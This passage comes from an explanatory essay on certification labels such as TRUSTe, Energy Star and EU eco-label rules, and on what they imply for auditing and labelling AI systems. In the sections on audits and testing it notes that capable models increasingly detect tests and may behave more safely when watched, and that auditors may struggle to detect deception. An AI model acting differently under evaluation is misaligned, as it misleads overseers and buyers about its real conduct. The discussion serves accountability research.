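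Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had much to gain from a seal and could get one easily, because TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. TRUSTe also rarely punished its members. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change its practices.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, about 1%, though the numbers are too small to establish that its members were safer than average. Both seals charged the companies they certified, BBBOnLine up to $7,000 a year and TRUSTe up to $7,999, but BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. This led to a backlog of applications, and BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates before closing the scheme to new applicants. Careful checking can therefore reduce the risk that comes from companies paying for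 their own certification, but it may also limit how many companies a label covers.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to make changes first. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more basic problem is that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid everything SiteAdvisor measured. A site could send hundreds of e-mails a week and still comply. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have followed the rules, which would make them examples of means-ends decoupling.

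In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, and the FTC approved the final order in March 2015. TRUSTe also ran an official safe harbour under the US children's online privacy law, so its checks had legal as well as commercial importance. NTIA's idea of a safe harbour for certified AI would give certification bodies the same kind of responsibility.

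### Greenwashing and Europe's new label rules

Many environmental labels involve little outside checking. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* cites European Commission findings that three quarters of products sold in the EU carry a green claim and that more than half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. Almost half of the 230 eco-labels in the EU have very weak verification or none.

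The first of these findings combines different faults. A shampoo described as "green" may be no worse than its competitors, but nobody can test the claim until the maker says what it means. The finding about eco-labels concerns their procedures, so we can't infer from it how many labelled products fail the criteria. That number may be unknown, because so little verification is done.

Since 27 September 2026, Directive 2024/825 has prohibited sustainability labels unless a public authority established them or they are based on a certification scheme. According to the European Commission's summary, the scheme must meet minimum standards of transparency and credibility, and an independent third party must oversee the process. A company can no longer design a leaf symbol and award it to its own products. The Carbon Trust's *ECGT Directive explained* notes that the directive also bans most generic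 claims, such as "eco-friendly" and "climate neutral".

It is too early to know how well this will work. *EmpCo Directive* (2026), published by ClimatePartner, which advises companies on climate claims, reports that many member states missed the March 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) reports that companies also have no clear way of proving that a claim is true. The directive ends self-certification for sustainability labels, much as the 2011 reform did for Energy Star. But Gujarat's auditors were also third parties, and requiring outside oversight will achieve little if the overseers have reasons to be lenient.

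### What an AI auditor would need

AI companies have more to hide from an auditor than a refrigerator maker does, and some of it is legitimately secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a system for auditing the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Its lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The proposed system grades audits by depth, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much confidence a result deserves.

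| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system from the outside, some internal information and the company's written statements | Possible now |
| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, samples of training and testing logs, and staff in several departments | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
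| AAL-3 | Several years | Full inner workings of systems, with continuous monitoring and authority to investigate any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Systems, computing hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI or insure against its risks, which could gain from more auditing. The paper nevertheless acknowledges the limits of the audits now available. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. An AAL-1 auditor tests a real system, so a fictitious product like GAO's alarm clock would not pass. But the auditor relies on the company's word for much of what happened during training. A label based on AAL-1 would be partly self-certification, and buyers should be able to see that from the label.

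Access also determines whether the auditor has examined the right product. An Energy Star certification body can buy a refrigerator from a shop. An AI auditor could open an ordinary customer account, but the company may offer other customers a version with weaker safeguards, or use a riskier model internally. It can also change a system's behaviour without changing the underlying model, by altering the system's instructions, filters or tools. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-2, auditors develop a statistical signature of the model they tested and use it to confirm that customers are getting the same model.

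The paper asks auditors to disclose financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit. An obvious candidate is a central fund like Gujarat's, which developers could pay into and the label's owner could use to hire and assign auditors. This would be hard to sustain in a voluntary scheme, because a developer assigned a strict auditor could leave for a rival label. It would work better if large customers or governments insisted on a particular label.

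Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a body with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Surprise checks like those in Gujarat would give such a body evidence. The Gujarat checks worked because a second team could measure the same pollutants at the same outlet, typically ten days later. To repeat an AI audit, the second team would need the same access, an agreed test and the same version of the system, which the company might already have replaced. A label's owner could require developers to preserve each audited version. Even then, some systems may behave differently when they detect a test.

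The last requirement is a way to withdraw the label quickly. EPA disqualifies a refrigerator after a failed test and a chance to appeal, which is reasonable for a product that changes little. An AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want its conclusions to lapse automatically once their main assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically and after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for daily changes. Automatic expiry would also protect buyers from a negligent certification body. TRUSTe's clients could keep their seals when it skipped an annual review, but under this rule they would have lost them.

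## Do labels change behaviour, and can AI be measured for one?

An accurate label achieves little if buyers ignore it, or if manufacturers would have made the same products without it. Some of the best evidence on both points comes from American refrigerators. A refrigerator's electricity use depends little on its owner's habits, so researchers can estimate a buyer's running costs from the model and the local electricity price.

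### How buyers use the label

Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, studied refrigerator sales at a large US retailer from 2008 to 2011. The Energy Star mark showed shoppers only whether a refrigerator qualified, while the compulsory yellow EnergyGuide label gave its yearly electricity use and an estimated running cost based on the national average electricity price.

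In April 2008 EPA began requiring Energy Star refrigerators to use at least 20% less electricity than the federal minimum standard allowed, up from 15%, and about half the models on the US market lost the label. Houde could therefore compare sales of the same refrigerator in the same shop with and without the label. Wide regional differences in electricity prices also helped Houde test whether buyers cared about running costs.

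Buyers who rely on the label behave differently from buyers who compare costs. If two certified refrigerators use different amounts of electricity, the first group treats them as equally efficient, while the second prefers the one that is cheaper to run, especially where electricity is expensive. Houde used such patterns in about 137,000 purchases by homeowners to estimate the size of each group:

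| Household income | Compare running costs | Rely on the label | Ignore both | Extra amount label-reliant buyers would pay, beyond the value of the energy saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are large for a product that cost about $1,300 on average. In 2008 the average certified refrigerator used 68 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year less than the average uncertified one, saving about $8. Buyers may have enjoyed doing something for the environment or taken the label as a sign of general quality. Houde cannot separate these explanations, but buyers are making a mistake only in the second case.

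The label's effect on total energy use is ambiguous. It helps shoppers who would otherwise ignore energy, but those who would have compared running costs may see the label, stop looking and miss a more efficient model. Houde simulated removing Energy Star while keeping the shops, products and prices the same, and found that refrigerator buyers would be better off by roughly $5 to $12 each. This calculation treats buyers' extra willingness to pay for the label as a mistake and leaves out the benefits of less pollution. The amounts are so small that they are better evidence that the label did buyers little good than that it harmed them.

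Rebates for certified models influenced buyers less than price cuts of the same size, perhaps because buyers had to fill in a form to claim them. Among buyers who paid attention to energy, a $1 rebate had about the same effect as a 35-cent price cut in the lowest income group and a 10-cent cut in the highest.

### How manufacturers respond

Manufacturers redesign their products to get the label. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examined the energy efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the US market between 2003 and 2011. Most models just met either the federal minimum or the Energy Star specification. When EPA announced a stricter specification, manufacturers introduced qualifying models within the year and later discontinued models that had lost the label. But few models did much better than the specification required.

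Firms also charged more for certified models. Houde estimated the premium in three ways:

- The first compared prices before and after the 2008 change.
- The second used 16 of the 21 models that unexpectedly lost the label in January 2010, after a competitor reported that a faulty test procedure had understated their electricity use. Manufacturers' suggested prices for these models fell by about 6% relative to other certified refrigerators. The retailer's own prices fell too, but recovered after about 12 weeks.
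- The third compared 50 pairs of refrigerators that looked identical to a shopper but used different amounts of electricity.

These comparisons suggest a premium of 1% to 6%, though none is conclusive on its own. For example, the 2008 change coincided with a recession, and the models that lost the label in 2010 also had to display higher running costs.

Houde concludes that firms capture most, if not all, of the value of the electricity saved, but the paper's figures seem to support a weaker claim. The two refrigerators in a pair typically differed by 80 kWh a year, worth about $100 over the refrigerator's life, while a premium of 1% to 6% on a $1,000 refrigerator is $10 to $60. However, buyers also pay for the better insulation or other parts that save the electricity, so their net gain before the premium is less than $100.

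The premium supports the lemons argument for AI labels, because it shows that firms can earn more from a quality buyers cannot see. But firms earn it by reaching the threshold, so an AI developer might have as little reason as a refrigerator maker to go beyond it.

Certified refrigerators tended to be larger and were more likely to have an ice maker, and the specification allows such models more electricity. This may help explain why, in 2010, the average certified refrigerator used only 24 kWh a year less than the average uncertified one, a saving of less than $3. This looks like means-ends decoupling, in which products meet a standard but meeting it does little to achieve the standard's purpose.

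### How much energy has Energy Star saved?

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Impacts* credits the programme and its partners with saving 520 billion kWh of electricity and $42 billion in energy costs in 2020, and with preventing 400 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. These were still the latest annual figures when the Congressional Research Service updated its overview in November 2026.

Nobody can measure these savings directly, because they depend on what people would have bought and what manufacturers would have made without Energy Star. According to EPA's *Technical Notes*, the agency estimates savings from products by counting shipments of certified products, subtracting the number it thinks would have sold anyway, and multiplying the remainder by a standard figure for the energy each one saves. EPA assumes that certified products just meet the specification and that uncertified ones just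 meet the federal minimum, where one exists.

Suppose manufacturers ship a million certified refrigerators and EPA estimates that 400,000 would have sold without the label. If each of the other 600,000 uses 80 kWh a year less than the model its buyer would otherwise have chosen, the programme saves 48 million kWh a year. If 700,000 would have sold anyway, the saving falls to 24 million. If the difference per refrigerator is also only 40 kWh, the saving falls to 12 million, a quarter of the original estimate, with the same number of labels.

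The EPA Office of Inspector General has questioned the data and assumptions behind Energy Star's reported savings. In *Improvements Needed to Validate Reported ENERGY STAR Benefits* (2008), it called the savings reported for 2006 inaccurate. For 18 of 29 product categories, the auditors could not reconcile the original shipment data with the totals used to calculate the savings. EPA disagreed with many of the conclusions.

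A year later the EPA Office of Inspector General found that products without the label also met the specification, and warned that the claimed benefits might not be valid. Electricity Forum's *Audit finds vulnerability of EnergyStar program* cites an inspector general's audit in which 80% of unlabelled computer monitors and 60% of unlabelled printers met the requirements. Someone who bought one of those monitors instead of a labelled one probably gave up little efficiency. But the label may have helped make efficient monitors common.

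EPA's assumptions describe the existing refrigerator market fairly well, since most models cluster at either the federal minimum or the Energy Star requirement. Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, simulated the market without the label and found that more refrigerators would only just meet the federal minimum, but a few would be so far above the Energy Star requirement that the overall efficiency of the models on offer would rise.

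This is a simulation of one product, and its result depends on many shoppers comparing running costs, which the compulsory EnergyGuide label helps them do. Most AI buyers have no comparable label. A voluntary AI label would therefore be less likely to distract them from better information, and might do more good than Energy Star does for refrigerators.

### Do labels make people trust AI?

Experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) describes one that found labels increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of this. Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that labels work best for systems people already consider moderately trustworthy, and make less difference when trust is very high or very low. Research on online shopping has also been inconsistent. One group of researchers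 found no effect, then found a strong one years later.

A label that increases trust in an AI system is good only if the system deserves that trust. Researchers could test this by having people use both reliable and unreliable systems, with and without labels, and checking whether the labels led them to rely more on the reliable ones. The TRUSTe privacy seal would probably have failed such a test, since websites that carried it were less trustworthy on average than those that did not.

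Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, and showed them prototype labels for two image-recognition models. The labels resembled those on European appliances and covered energy use as well as accuracy. One interviewee compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the label consumer-friendly, "if what it says is true". Interviewees generally liked the labels, and some paid more attention to energy use after seeing them. Their trust depended partly on who issued the label, but they disagreed about whether that should be the developer or an outside body. The participants were volunteers, five of whom had worked with at least one of the researchers, and none had to spend money based on a label.

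### AI Energy Score

Energy use is probably the easiest quality of an AI model to label, because a meter can measure it. AI Energy Score rates models from one to five stars. It is a project of Salesforce, Cohere, Carnegie Mellon University and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The first ratings, in February 2025, covered 166 models, according to Salesforce.

The project tests models on ten tasks, such as generating text, transcribing speech and finding objects in pictures. Each task has 1,000 examples drawn equally from three existing datasets. According to Hugging Face, every official test runs on the same type of processor, an NVIDIA H100, and the rating depends on how much energy the processor uses. That figure should stay the same unless the model, task or hardware changes.

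The stars are relative, and the project recalculates them about every six months, so a model can lose a star simply because newer models use less energy. This keeps the rating from becoming outdated in the way the Energy Star specification for clothes washers has, but buyers need to know when a model received its stars.

Hugging Face's explanation of the stars is also ambiguous. It describes dividing the range of energy use into five equal bands, but also says that the 20% of models using the least energy get five stars. For example, if five models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 watt-hours, equal bands would give the first four models five stars each and the last model one star, while ranking them in fifths would give each model a different number of stars. Even when the measurement is straightforward, the scheme's owner has to decide what counts as good.

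The star ratings compare text-generation models only with others that need similar hardware. A five-star large model may therefore use much more energy than a one-star small one, just as a large certified refrigerator may use more than a small uncertified one. The ratings also exclude training energy and answer quality. A model that is often wrong could earn five stars, so Hugging Face advises users to check accuracy separately. EPA's Energy Star criteria, by contrast, require products to keep the features and performance that buyers want.

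The AI Energy Score project can test open models automatically, because anyone can download them. Closed models are tested in a secure software environment, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. Whoever uploads the log files from the test must attest to the results. If the developer uploads them, the rating is close to self-certification, although the standard procedure makes honest mistakes less likely. Salesforce says it was the first developer to disclose scores for its own closed models.

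A second version of the ratings added a test of reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering. Plushcap's *AI Energy Score v2*, a summary of the announcement, reports that reasoning models use substantially more energy than others. A good score on the older text-generation test may therefore be a poor guide for buyers to how much energy a model uses when reasoning.

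### Why safety and fairness are harder to certify

Fairness has no agreed unit of measurement. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool that recommends exactly those 90 people makes no errors for either group, so it passes a test that compares error rates. It fails a test that requires equal recommendation rates, because it recommends 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The owner of a fairness label has to choose between these tests and then decide how large a difference to allow. Energy Star's managers also have to choose a threshold, but they can start from a federal minimum standard and an agreed unit, the kilowatt-hour.

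A tool that passes a certification test may still do badly elsewhere. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that results depend on who uses a system, for what purpose, under what supervision and on which people. A hiring tool tested on applications for office jobs may be less accurate for warehouse jobs. Its results can also change after certification if different people apply, employers find new uses for it or the developer updates the software. Aviation and medicine deal with similar problems partly by collecting reports of accidents and side effects after a product is in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the United States has no standard compulsory system for reporting AI failures.

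Laboratory tests can mislead buyers of appliances too. *Energy Star Ratings, For More Efficient Greenwashing*, by the advocacy group CEH, describes a magazine's tests of refrigerators around 2010. Refrigerators generally used about 20% more electricity in these tests than their EnergyGuide labels indicated, which suggests that the magazine's conditions were more demanding than the official ones. Four models, two from LG and two from Samsung, used between 33% and about 50% more than claimed.

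These results do not show that any of the refrigerators was designed to mislead the laboratory, but a manufacturer could in principle program an appliance's electronic controls to save power when they detect test conditions. An inspector could check for this by changing the room temperature, opening the door more often or metering a refrigerator in someone's kitchen.

Tests of AI models can be unreliable even if nobody programs the models to cheat, because the most capable ones increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a warning from METR, which evaluates AI models, that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold developers accountable. The errors may also be systematic, because a model that behaves more safely whenever it detects a test will look just as safe when the test is repeated.

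An evaluator can try to make a test resemble ordinary use, much as an inspector can vary the conditions in which a refrigerator is tested. But no single instrument measures every kind of harm a model might cause, and the evaluator may not know which details distinguish the test from ordinary use. Monitoring a system in use would help if someone notices and reports the harm.

### Certifying the developer instead

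A certification body can avoid some of these problems by assessing how a developer works. It can check whether the company tests every update, investigates complaints and gives someone the authority to delay a release. The findings do not depend on whether a model can recognise a test, and they may remain valid when the company replaces the model. The ISO/IEC 42001 standard for managing AI takes this approach.

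Good procedures do not guarantee good results. A developer might test every update for bias and still miss a problem that appears only when employers use the tool. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to cars, which people trust because they pass safety tests and someone follows up on accidents, as well as because the factory is well run. Factories certified under ISO 14001 performed only slightly better on pollution than similar uncertified ones.

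A company's procedures can also change without outsiders noticing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues mention that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft closed its Ethics & Society division and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety work. A certificate based on the old arrangements would have needed a new assessment, although these changes do not prove that the companies' products became less safe.

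Certifying a developer's processes would be more useful if it also required evidence of results. A certification body could require the maker of a hiring tool to collect outcomes from employers, publish error rates for different groups and report serious failures. Buyers could then compare tools, and the certification body could later use the data to set a threshold, though this would not prove that a tool was fair.
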